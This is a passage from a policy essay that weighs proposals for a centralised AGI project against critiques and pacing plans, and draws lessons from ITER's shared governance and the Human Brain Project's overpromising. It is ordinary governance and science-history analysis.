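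Bostrom's main reason is that property law already exists and works fairly well, whereas a treaty organisation would take years to set up and would be untested. Governments would also have to find enormous sums for a "CERN for AGI". Its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, so it would struggle to prevent espionage. And it would still have competitors unless every capable country agreed to ban them.

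The obvious danger is that the US government would seize such a valuable company. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and making them run only while enough of the participating governments keep sending a coded signal. This closely resembles MacAskill's kill switches and depends on the same unproven engineering.

Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than nationalisation. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, the score would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of humanity would own everything. This comparison is reasonable for wealth but poor for control, since under Bostrom's illustrative voting rules, founders with 1% of the shares would have 91% of the votes if everyone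 else held ordinary shares.

Bostrom is less opposed to a single project than he first appears. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and in the one-company version the government could ban its competitors or help it buy them. That would be a monopoly like MacAskill's, but with private owners. Bostrom mainly objects to government ownership and new treaties. He also concedes that other countries might see a government-run project as more legitimate, and might prefer one whose profits the United States could not tax.

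### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a single AGI project in which the United States races China to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept two assumptions behind the race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act to survive. But they argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

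If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, China or Russia would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race. If its rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. The project would be hard to keep secret because it would need huge data centres. If its rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

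Even if the project survives all that, it can gain a decisive advantage only if AI improves so abruptly that nobody can catch up, which is also when its makers would have the least time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

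| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The numbers are illustrative, but the worse a race would be for both sides, the less each needs to trust the other to hold back. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

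The outcome depends on the payoff for racing alone. A government confident of winning, and of controlling what it built, might value racing alone above 10, and would then race whatever the other side did. Fear can also make a government race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it races. Katzke and Futerman also assume that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That looks optimistic, since companies train their most powerful models for ordinary customers.

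Their argument applies to MacAskill's design, which leaves China out at first, but not to a project that includes both the United States and China. One co-author of the Forethought analysis thought the case for such a joint project was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because Washington can regulate its own companies but not China's. The same co-author thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to one.

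### Red lines and inspectors

Some critics would rather restrict AI development than reorganise it. Barnett and Scher wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. Based on judgement rather than measurement, they rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a bad permanent outcome such as global dictatorship. They rate it as low-risk only for misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors. They rate today's lightly regulated competition no better on loss of control and worse on misuse. They want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it.

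Campaigners for an international treaty make a more practical objection to a "CERN for AI". Governments could merge all the leading companies and pause, but the companies would resist. They could fund a centre for safety research, but nobody would have to act on its findings. Governments are most likely to build a new public laboratory that tries to catch up. Unless everyone else paused, it would stay two or three generations of models behind and do little for safety.

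These campaigners therefore want red lines first, meaning limits that no developer may cross, such as a ban on AI that improves itself without adequate human control. Next they want an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The ozone treaties developed in a similar order, with a general convention in 1985 and specific controls in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The proposal assumes that enforcement is the main obstacle. If the main obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, a research centre would be much more useful than these campaigners suggest.

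Inspectorates have also run into trouble. An article in Lawfare examines the difficulties that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons had with Iran, Syria and Russia, and warns that plans for an AI version must account for them. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports having inspectors who know where the biggest data centres are and can enter them. But he thinks Iran shows that such an agency could not prevent international crises by itself.

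The two ideas can also work together. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whose proposal appears in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, wants both an inspectorate and a joint project. Under his plan, only countries that accepted verifiable rules could import large numbers of AI chips, and the joint project would do the frontier training.

### Pacing several developers

In autumn 2026 the companies themselves proposed ways to slow down without merging. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training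 runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also delayed training of its own (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

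A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring this with perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but later stages of training can make a model much more capable without improving its score, so a company could stay within the limit and still race ahead.

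Both plans aim to provide the extra time that advocates want from a merger. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is nearly as long as the "few months" that MacAskill thinks could be hugely valuable. American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the length of any delay would still depend on the American lead, and separate companies would have a smaller lead than a merged project. But nobody would get a monopoly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

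The companies have an interest in staying separate, and the leading ones have an interest in rules that slow everyone down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's criticism of the race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the November outline was poorly received outside Anthropic.

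Critics of having several projects might also say that rules this strict amount to centralisation. The reader who proposed the urn made that argument in 2024 about any system in which one authority decides who may train which models. Davidson and Hadshar disagreed, because they worry about one organisation having sole control of the technology, and a regulator that can stop a training run does not own the resulting model.

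### The argument from the megaproject record

Apart from the exchange about fusion, these critics say little about how large public projects have performed. An argument from that record can be put together from four premises:

1. Large public science projects usually miss their promised cost, date or goal.
2. The main causes are shared control, promises that nobody checks, an early choice of method and unstable funding.
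3. A single AGI project would have the same causes of trouble.
4. A project with a monopoly leaves no fallback if it fails.

If all four are true, governments that put AGI development into one project should expect it to disappoint them, with nobody ready to take over.

The first premise is a reconstruction. Bostrom comes closest to stating it when he writes that international governance organisations are often slow and may not be capable of running a competitive AGI project, but he is not discussing science projects. ITER, the Human Brain Project, the Fifth Generation project and the Super Collider each missed at least one of their promises, but four projects chosen for their troubles can't support the "usually" in the premise.

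The second premise is partly borrowed from others. Almost everyone worries about shared control, including Brundage and MacAskill. The view about choosing a method early is held by the readers who blamed central funding for the slow progress of fusion. Nobody in the AGI debate cited here names unchecked promises or unstable funding as a general cause of failure, and those two come from the histories of the Human Brain Project and the Super Collider. Bostrom worries about how much money governments would have to find, which is a different question from whether they would keep paying.

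Several people have argued for parts of the third premise. Davidson and Hadshar expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and Bostrom expects an international one to be slow to set up. A LessWrong reader added that a company's speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and software. A single project would probably make these decisions less well than the best of several competitors. Extending the premise to all four causes is a reconstruction, and it may hold for only some designs. For example, MacAskill's project would share less control than ITER does, because the United States could make most decisions alone.

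Davidson and Hadshar support the fourth premise by arguing that several projects give more chances of solving the safety problem. The premise is nearly true by definition for MacAskill's design, although China could still carry on developing AI, and it applies equally to Bostrom's one-company version. It fails for the two European designs, which would not be monopolies. Someone who wants AI to slow down might not mind losing the fallback.

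This argument is in tension with the fear of concentrated power, because a project that never builds AGI can't use it to dominate anyone. Still, a critic who is unsure whether the project would fail can reasonably worry about both. The project could also fall behind schedule and concentrate power at the same time, if governments kept the ban on its rivals anyway.

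## ITER: can many governments run one project?

ITER is an expensive test of whether governments can share control of a project. Its seven members, some of them open rivals, have worked together on one machine since 2006. None has left, but the project's most important experiments have been delayed by about eighteen years.

### Four schedules

The project goes back to Mikhail Gorbachev's proposal for joint fusion research at the Geneva summit of November 1985. The United States left in the late 1990s, when ITER was still only a design, and rejoined in 2003. Japan and the European Union then competed to host the reactor until the members chose Cadarache, in southern France, in June 2005. The members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, it took effect in October 2007, and construction began in 2010.

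By then the first schedule had failed. In 2008 the members delayed the first plasma, when the machine first runs, from 2016 to 2018. In November 2009 the EU proposed delaying it again, to as late as 2021. The EU's costs had at least doubled since 2006, and it was making many of the parts that everyone else was waiting for. The other members replied that Europe had outbid Japan for the right to host ITER and should keep its promises. Evgeny Velikhov, a senior Russian physicist, told Vladimir Putin that Europe had turned out to be "a weak link".

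Physics Today's *ITER collaboration defuses standoff* (2010) describes the compromise date of late 2019. "Asia won out against Europe," a Japanese member of ITER's council said. The members settled on the year first, then checked their production plans to confirm they could meet it. This looks more like haggling than forecasting, and even Europe's date would have been far too early.

| Plan | First experiments | Deuterium-tritium fuel | Cost as people estimated it |
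|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 agreement | 2016 | About 2021 | €5 billion |
| 2010 baseline | Late 2019, later 2020 | 2026 | At least €16 billion by 2014 |
| 2016 baseline | December 2025 | 2035 | €4.6 billion more |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

Adding up the last column doesn't give a reliable total. Members pay for most of ITER in components, and ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* explains that most governments don't have to publish what those components cost them. The extra €5 billion in the 2024 plan covers only the central organisation's costs.

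The ITER Council, on which all the members sit, uses the 2024 plan to manage the work but had not formally approved it by September 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors. The plan moves the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059. The ITER agreement expires in 2042, and the Council can extend it by ten years, to 2052, which is still seven years before the project would end. The auditors warn that members could refuse to sign an extension. A French decree also requires the reactor to be running by April 2037, unless France grants more time.

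Progress against this plan has been good. In October 2026, Europe delivered its last section of the reactor vessel, the last large component the site was waiting for. Crews lowered the seventh of the nine main modules into place in November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives the second quarter of 2027 as the latest date for the other two.

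### Who controls what

ITER has a central organisation in France, led by a director-general, and seven domestic agencies, one for each member. The agencies supply more than 90% of the hardware as in-kind contributions, meaning components or services that a member provides instead of cash. The EU is responsible for 45.5% of the total and each of the others for just over 9%.

Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, described in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* how a part gets made:

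1. The central organisation validates the design and writes the technical specification.
2. It signs an agreement with the domestic agency of the member that owes the part.
3. The agency invites bids and hires a company.
4. The company makes the part, and the agency pays for it.
5. The central organisation coordinates quality control, assembles the machine and answers to the French nuclear regulator.

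The director-general is therefore responsible for the finished reactor but has no contract with most of the companies building it. Each domestic agency is legally independent of him.

The payment rules make this worse, because members promised to deliver their components whatever they cost. If the central organisation changes a design, the member that owes the part pays for the change, so it has reason to resist. A member that delivers late can postpone its own spending while the others pay staff and contractors to wait. These incentives are an inference from the rules, but they fit Bigot's account of "bickering" over who should pay when something went wrong, and of design changes that went back and forth almost endlessly between the central organisation, the members and their suppliers. One of the largest buildings on the site, meant for winding magnets up to 24 metres across, had stood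 idle since December 2011 because contracts for its tools were late.

Robert Iotti, then chair of the ITER Council, wrote in *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* that any domestic agency could in effect block a decision by the director-general, and that the two sides had no effective way to settle disputes. He called the result "a loose collaboration of competing interests".

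Even senior staff at the centre had divided loyalties. Every member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department of the central organisation and also officially represented their home country.

Some insiders thought ITER's central organisation was making excuses. Gyung-Su Lee, a South Korean who chaired ITER's management advisory committee, said in 2010 that it was "not true at all" that the organisation had no power, and that it needed to lead. He may have been partly right, since later directors-general got more done under the same treaty.

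The members chose this system for political reasons. They wanted their companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, and they wanted the jobs. Norbert Holtkamp, who was in charge of construction in 2010, admitted that it was more complicated than having one body control the money, but said every member would end up with its own fusion industry. Seven governments might not have signed an agreement that sent all their money to France.

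### The 2013 assessment and the reforms

The ITER agreement requires a management assessment every two years. Bill Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment, which was much harsher than the two before it. It described the central organisation's decision-making as "ill-defined and poorly implemented". According to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion, the assessors recommended fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy, a realistic schedule and stronger systems engineering, which is the work of making sure separately designed parts function together.

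Iotti told a reporter that one could read the assessment as an indictment of the director-general, Osamu Motojima, but that some of the obstacles were beyond Motojima's control (report reproduced in The Dragon's Tales, 2014). ITER (2014) announced that in February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to all the recommendations.

Bigot took over in March 2015, on condition that he had full authority over the project. He did not change the treaty, and the domestic agencies kept their legal independence. But he set up a board of managers from the centre and the agencies, which met at least monthly to settle disputes, and mixed teams of 20 to 50 people to deal with technical problems. He also asked members to pay into a reserve fund in proportion to their shares. This may have been the most important change, because a director-general with a reserve fund can pay for a design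 change without asking a government to do so. Bigot thought the fund should be about 20% of fabrication costs, and that it was naive not to have created one much earlier.

Relations had been surprisingly distant. In one early video meeting, colleagues at the Japanese, Indian, South Korean and Chinese agencies saw one another's faces for the first time, more than seven years after the agreement took effect.

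The reforms worked only in part. Johannes Schwemmer, who ran the European agency, later told Nuclear Engineering International that teamwork between the agencies had greatly increased. *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016) reported that an outside review had confirmed the cost and schedule of Bigot's new plan. But that plan failed too. In February 2017 Bigot assured American officials that progress was on schedule. A large magnet that was supposed to be ready within the month took almost three more years, and a section of the vessel due by the end of 2017 was not finished until April 2020.

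ITER was also slow to admit this to the public, even with seven governments on its Council. Its managers say they have said publicly since October 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date. Yet in July 2022 the project's website still gave the date as December 2025, according to Charles Seife's Scientific American article *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. Seife had to sue under the US Freedom of Information Act to get internal estimates.

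Performance has improved since Pietro Barabaschi succeeded Bigot, who died in 2022. According to slides by Barabaschi (2026), ITER completed 3% more work than planned in 2024 and 2025 (a schedule index of 1.03), and each euro it spent bought work budgeted at €1.15 (a cost index of 1.15). These are ITER's own figures, measured against a plan that it wrote in 2024 after years of delay. Still, Barabaschi achieved them with the same seven members and the same treaty, which suggests that the structure makes good management difficult but not impossible.

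### One steel vessel

The vacuum vessel shows how these problems affected a single component. It is a doughnut-shaped steel chamber, 19.4 metres across, that will hold the plasma. Manufacturers make it in nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes, which workers weld together on site.

The members originally gave seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. India got the shielding inside the walls, and Russia and Korea shared the ports. Bigot thought having two manufacturers for the sectors was a mistake. Each had its own techniques and margins for error, and each had to build mock-ups and prove that its processes worked. By 2015 he estimated that the arguments over changes had cost tens of millions of euros, but it was too late to start again with one manufacturer. In 2016 the members moved two of Europe's sectors to Korea.

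Korea delivered its first sector in 2020. To make a module, crews combined each sector with two magnets and a thermal shield, a layer of silver-plated panels that protects the magnets from heat so they can operate at minus 269°C. In May 2022 crews lowered the first complete module into the reactor pit.

The reactor had two serious faults. Welding together the four segments of each vacuum vessel sector had bent the sector's outer edges too far out of shape for the automatic machines that were supposed to join the sectors. The second fault was in the thermal shield, which has about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe welded to its panels. The manufacturer had cleaned the panels with hydrochloric acid before silver-plating them, and traces of chlorine trapped near the welds slowly cracked the pipes. Tests in late 2021 found leaks in a part delivered a year and a half earlier, and by September 2022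 engineers had found shallower cracks elsewhere.

Engineers could perhaps have repaired the edges inside the pit, but they couldn't reach the pipes there. Barabaschi had the module lifted out and taken apart. The expected delay was about three years, according to Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues in *Recovery of ITER sector modules from critical issues*. Workers replaced the pipes, added weld metal where it was missing from the edges, and cut the edges to shape with portable milling machines designed for the job. During the repair, some panels corroded in the damp air of a port after a customs inspection. The first repaired module went into the pit in April 2025.

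The evidence suggests that splitting the vessel between countries did not cause these defects. In ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair*, engineers trace the distorted edges to welding techniques that both the Korean and the European manufacturers used, so all nine sectors needed work. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* attributes the cracked pipes mainly to a weakness in the design of their attachment. Noh and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should machine the edges last, after the welding that distorts them. A central manager with authority over the factories might have required this, but might also have overlooked the need for it.

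Splitting the work also had some benefit. Europe made its sectors later and learned from Korea's mistakes, according to Marc Lachaise, who now runs the European agency. The main harm came earlier, in the years of duplicated testing and argument before any sector was ready to install.

### Other explanations

Sharing the work among governments can't explain all of the delay, because ITER is also extremely difficult to build. It will be nearly ten times the size of any existing fusion reactor of its type, and its largest set of magnets will store almost 40 times as much energy as the record holder, a magnet at CERN. Projects under much tighter control have also run very late. The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA led, was supposed to take ten years and cost a little over $1 billion. It took twenty years and cost more than $10 billion.

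The design was also incomplete when the members signed. Iotti writes that a project like this needs to start with a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organisation, a cost estimate backed by industry and someone in charge. ITER lacked many of these. Its original estimate did not use industry's figures, and its managers had to finish the design while hiring the people who would do it.

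The French regulator caused some of the later delay. In January 2022 it refused to let assembly continue until ITER could show that workers would have enough protection from radiation. Adding shielding might have made the reactor too heavy for its earthquake-resistant foundations. In 2023 the regulator also found that some welders had falsified qualifications, and ITER banned the company that had supplied the welders. ITER's spokesman, Laban Coblentz, complained of "excessive conservatism" over radiation. Relations have since improved. ITER (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vessel from rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

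The vessel sector and the magnet that Bigot had expected in 2017 were both already years late when the pandemic began closing factories and slowing shipping and inspections. The pandemic's cost also looks small. Europe's agency estimates that inflation caused by Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine will add €246 million to its costs, in 2008 prices, whereas the 2024 plan was the main reason for a €4.2 billion increase in European contributions.

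Seife's documents help to separate these causes. In November 2021 managers privately expected a delay of about 17 months. By June 2022 they expected about 35 months, mostly because of late components and supply problems. That estimate did not yet include the defects in the vessel and the thermal shield. Coblentz thought those defects alone would add about two years, but that much of the repair could overlap with the other work.

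The unfinished design and weak central authority probably account for most of the trouble before 2015, and they made each other worse. An incomplete design requires many changes, and at ITER a change could become a negotiation between governments over who would pay. Technical defects matter more after 2020, and a project run by a single government might well have had them too.

Iotti still denies that ITER's governance model is wrong for international science, and thinks the project would be "in far better shape" if the right conditions had existed at the beginning. But one of his conditions is having someone in charge, and the treaty made that very hard by keeping the domestic agencies independent. His defence makes most sense for international projects in general, or for ITER after its members agreed to let a director-general lead it.

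### How CERN does it

CERN, which AGI advocates cite far more often than ITER, gives its management much more control. Members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to their national income, so none of them owes a particular magnet that it could hold back. A single Council, in which each member state has one vote, approves the budget and appoints a director-general, whose staff design the accelerators and hire the contractors.

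CERN's members also care about jobs at home, so its purchasing rules let companies from countries that have won few contracts match the lowest bid under some conditions. That gives governments some of what ITER's members wanted, but CERN still holds the contract.

In-kind contributions can also work in moderation. Countries outside CERN, including the United States and Japan, supplied components for the Large Hadron Collider, and universities around the world built parts of its detectors. But CERN had been running accelerators for decades and paid for most of the machine itself, so it could cope with a late part more easily than a new organisation that depended on others for nearly everything.

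Cash payments would have been harder to arrange at ITER than at CERN. CERN's founders were European neighbours, and scientists from any of them could easily work in Geneva. ITER's members include China, India, Russia and the United States, and they joined largely to build up their own industries. An AGI project could probably copy CERN's rules if its members were like CERN's, but it would have to persuade members like ITER's to give up doing the work at home.

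### Why members stay

Governments have had plenty of reasons to leave ITER. In 2016 the US Department of Energy was considering whether to recommend that the United States stay. Russia is still a member despite the war in Ukraine and European sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma over relying on Russian expertise and technology.

ITER's members have stayed partly because they are locked in. Under the ITER agreement, a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, so leaving saves little money. Members have also spent years making parts that are useless anywhere else. Because they spend mostly at home, cutting the spending would hurt their own companies. Having members build parts at home slowed ITER down, but it has probably also helped it survive.

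Staying can still be rational. Money already spent is a bad reason to continue, but the large components are now on site, so finishing costs far less than starting again. Each government has to judge whether the results in the late 2030s will justify the remaining cost, which depends partly on what everyone else builds in the meantime.

### Private competitors

ITER's designers chose its magnets before better superconductors were available in useful quantities. The newer materials can produce much stronger magnetic fields, which matters a great deal for fusion. The pressure of plasma that a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field strength, and the fusion power from each cubic metre rises roughly with the square of the pressure. Power per cubic metre therefore rises with the fourth power of the field:

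fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (field strength)⁴

Doubling the magnetic field gives about sixteen times the fusion power from the same volume, if nothing else changes. The field at the centre of ITER's plasma will be 5.3 tesla, according to slides by ITER's Becoulet. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, designed its experimental reactor SPARC for about 12 tesla. By the same rule, SPARC would produce about 26 times as much power per cubic metre, though the real advantage is smaller because the two plasmas differ in other ways. A much smaller machine could therefore do much of ITER's work.

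The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* estimates that Commonwealth Fusion Systems' planned power plant, ARC, will cost $2.5–4 billion and be ready in the early 2030s, against $20–24 billion or more for ITER. These figures deserve some suspicion, because ARC's cost is a projection and ITER also looked cheap before construction began. But if ARC is ready anywhere near that date, a company will have a working fusion plant before ITER starts using deuterium-tritium fuel.

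This is technical lock-in, though ITER's managers can change some things. The 2024 plan replaces beryllium with tungsten as the material facing the plasma because, as Barabaschi pointed out, nobody plans to use beryllium in a real reactor. The delay made this change possible, but the new wall needs more heating power, which means adding 48 gyrotrons, devices that heat plasma with microwaves. The managers cannot replace the magnets, because the whole machine has been designed around them.

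Barabaschi says he welcomes the private companies, and ITER has started sharing its knowledge with them, but the European auditors list competition from fusion projects elsewhere as a threat to ITER's relevance. Governments are also preparing for a future in which ITER is only one of several routes to fusion power. Feore reports that the European Commission's strategy of December 2026 favours no particular technology and aims to have rules and finance for commercial plants in place by 2034, the year ITER is supposed to start research. Two weeks earlier, France, which hosts ITER, had announced its own fusion strategy, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026).

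An AGI project would face this problem sooner, because AI methods change much faster than magnet technology and private companies are already ahead. MacAskill's design deals with the problem by banning rivals in member countries. That protects the project from competition, but it also removes the people most likely to notice that the project has chosen badly.

### What ITER implies for AGI designs

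We can only infer what ITER's record means for designs for an AGI project. Some features of those designs would avoid ITER's problems, while others would repeat them.

Weighted voting would let the United States settle most questions in MacAskill's project, but it helps less than one might expect. ITER's members could obstruct each other without using their votes because the domestic agencies had the contracts and the money, and a council majority cannot force a reluctant supplier to hurry. Voting rules matter much more if the project pays its suppliers directly and can switch to others.

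Contracting out, as MacAskill proposes, is the best protection. An existing AI company would bring an experienced organisation, realistic prices and a clear chain of command, which would meet most of Iotti's conditions. The project would still lack a complete design, since nobody knows exactly how to build AGI, so it would be even more important that engineers could change the plan without asking several governments to pay for it. The weak point is the choice of contractor, one of the few decisions the United States could not make alone. If the company performed badly, it might be as hard to replace as the manufacturers of ITER's vessel were.

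Spreading data centres over several countries looks much less risky than splitting up the construction of a reactor vessel. The data centres would contain similar equipment, so if Japan's were late, the project could use Canada's. But if engineers had to train one model across several sites at once, the slowest site could hold up the rest. And if each government paid for and built its own data centre, the project would depend on in-kind contributions, as ITER does, and couldn't order a member to fix delays in planning or power supply.

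MacAskill's kill switches would deliberately give members the power to obstruct the project, as a safeguard against an American takeover. But ITER's members used their leverage in ordinary arguments about money, and the founders of an AGI project might do the same. His plan to divide the model's encrypted weights is safer in this respect. If decryption required the agreement of two-thirds of nine founders, it would take four of them to block it, whereas a leader who could single-handedly shut down the data centres would have a veto.

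The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues comes closest to repeating ITER's mistake, because it would let members pay partly in kind. This would do little harm if members contributed chips or computing time, which are almost as good as cash. It would be dangerous if one member alone provided something the project couldn't replace, such as its secure facility or its safety-testing team. Governments would probably prefer to contribute those things, since they bring skilled jobs and knowledge.

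Petropoulos and colleagues avoid most of this by proposing one institution with its own budget and a strong executive director. But their preferred legal form, an EU Joint Undertaking, does not guarantee competence. Fusion for Energy, Europe's domestic agency for ITER, is also a Joint Undertaking. Japanese officials blamed some of the early delay on how new the agency was, and in 2025 the European auditors still found that its risk register did not properly cover the risks of ITER's latest plan.

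Brundage's approach is the furthest from ITER's. Members would commit computing power in small steps, so a member could leave early without losing much. That would avoid commitment lock-in, but lock-in is one of the things that has held ITER together through a war and four schedules. A project that members can easily leave may not last long enough to give anyone breathing room.

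## The Human Brain Project: can funders judge a scientific promise?

Physicists broadly understood what ITER's members were trying to build. The Human Brain Project's central claim had much less science behind it. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the project as one of two "flagships", research programmes worth about €1 billion each, after Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain in a supercomputer. Hardly anyone who approved the money was qualified to judge whether he could do it, and many qualified experts doubted it.

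### Markram's promise

Markram had a strong record as an experimenter. In 1994 he became the first scientist to record electrical signals from two living neurons at once, which helped researchers study how synapses, the connections between neurons, grow stronger. He later became frustrated that tens of thousands of neuroscience papers a year seemed to bring so little understanding and so few treatments. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* adds that he also had a personal reason, because his son has autism and Markram wanted to see the world as his son does.

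In 2005 Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL with an IBM supercomputer. His team simulated a cortical column, a small block of a rat's brain that some neuroscientists treat as a working unit. In a 2009 TED talk he proposed simulating the whole human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and he suggested that the model might be conscious. In other talks and articles he predicted that a simulated brain would help scientists discover drugs, replace some animal experiments and lead to new kinds of computers and robots.

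There was little evidence for this. When the Commission made its award, Markram had not published a comprehensive peer-reviewed account of what Blue Brain had found. He published a detailed simulation of a piece of sensory cortex in 2015. By 2021, Blue Brain's official completion date had moved to 2050, according to *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), a commentary on both projects by the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac. By the definition used here, promising to simulate the human brain within ten years was an overpromise, and probably the clearest one in any of the four projects.

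Markram could be much more modest when he spoke to scientists. In a 2011 interview with *Science*, he said his team was building a facility for making brain models, and that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. Researchers would book half a day on it, as they do on a telescope. A year later, the project's members described their goal as laying "the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research, and they quoted that line in the Human Brain Project's final brochure, *HBP pioneering digital neuroscience*.

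These statements give some support to the later defence that the project had always been about infrastructure. But the original grant proposal, which Pipa and colleagues quote, also included the ultimate aim of emulating the brain's computational abilities. Politicians and the public mostly heard about the simulated brain.

### How the promise won

In 2009 the Commission's digital directorate feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing, and it began planning the flagships, very large projects meant to help Europe take the lead. The Commission called for proposals in July 2010. Christoph Ebell, who became the Human Brain Project's executive director after its crisis, told Scientific American that this suited Markram perfectly, and that "he told them exactly what they wanted to hear".

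Six proposals reached the final, and a jury of 25 experts chose two. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, saying publicity could harm their careers and the quality of the procedure. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but the rest came from other fields. Because of the secrecy, neuroscientists outside the jury couldn't check whether anyone had asked the obvious questions.

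The jury's criteria included scientific vision, benefit to society and the size of the scientific community involved, all of which reward big promises. Ebell described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting version of the text, after which everyone, including the scientists, repeated the new claims. Community size was also a flawed measure of scientific support, because it partly reflected how much funding was on offer. More than 240 laboratories initially planned to take part, but Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, admit that they joined without believing some of the promises, because they thought such an opportunity was unlikely to come again.

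Frégnac blames the overpromising on the extreme competition for a billion-euro prize. To win, he told Horizons, "you may have to promise the moon". Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, said in a 2023 Nature retrospective, reprinted in Scientific American, that he was also unsure the project would have won without a ridiculously ambitious goal.

The Graphene Flagship, the contest's other winner, is a useful check on this explanation. It develops uses for a form of carbon one atom thick. It faced the same jury and the same temptations, but it attracted little controversy, and its director expected it to spend the full €1 billion. Its researchers were trying to commercialise a material that already existed, and they shared power among many groups. A huge prize therefore encourages exaggeration, but the exaggeration does more harm when the goal is further from what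 scientists already know.

### The billion euros

The Commission had committed to only about half of the project's headline budget of €1 billion. National governments, companies and other funders were supposed to provide the rest through "partnering projects". In 2014 Frégnac and Laurent called this second half "entirely hypothetical".

They were right to worry, because the partners eventually provided only about €200 million of the project's €607 million. If each side had owed €500 million, the partners' missing money would account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. Scientists had little reason to join, because they had to raise their own funds and then ask the project's managers to let them join, presumably in return for sharing their data. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies were reluctant to take part, just as the project's goals were widening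 and its EU funding was shrinking.

### The scientific dispute

Markram's method was bottom-up simulation. Researchers would gather as many measurements of real neurons as possible, including their shapes, electrical behaviour and connections, and use these to build virtual neurons in a computer. Where nobody knew the actual wiring, they would connect the neurons according to statistical rules. Then they would run the simulation and see what emerged. Markram thought neuroscientists needn't understand the brain before simulating it, because building the model would teach them how the brain worked.

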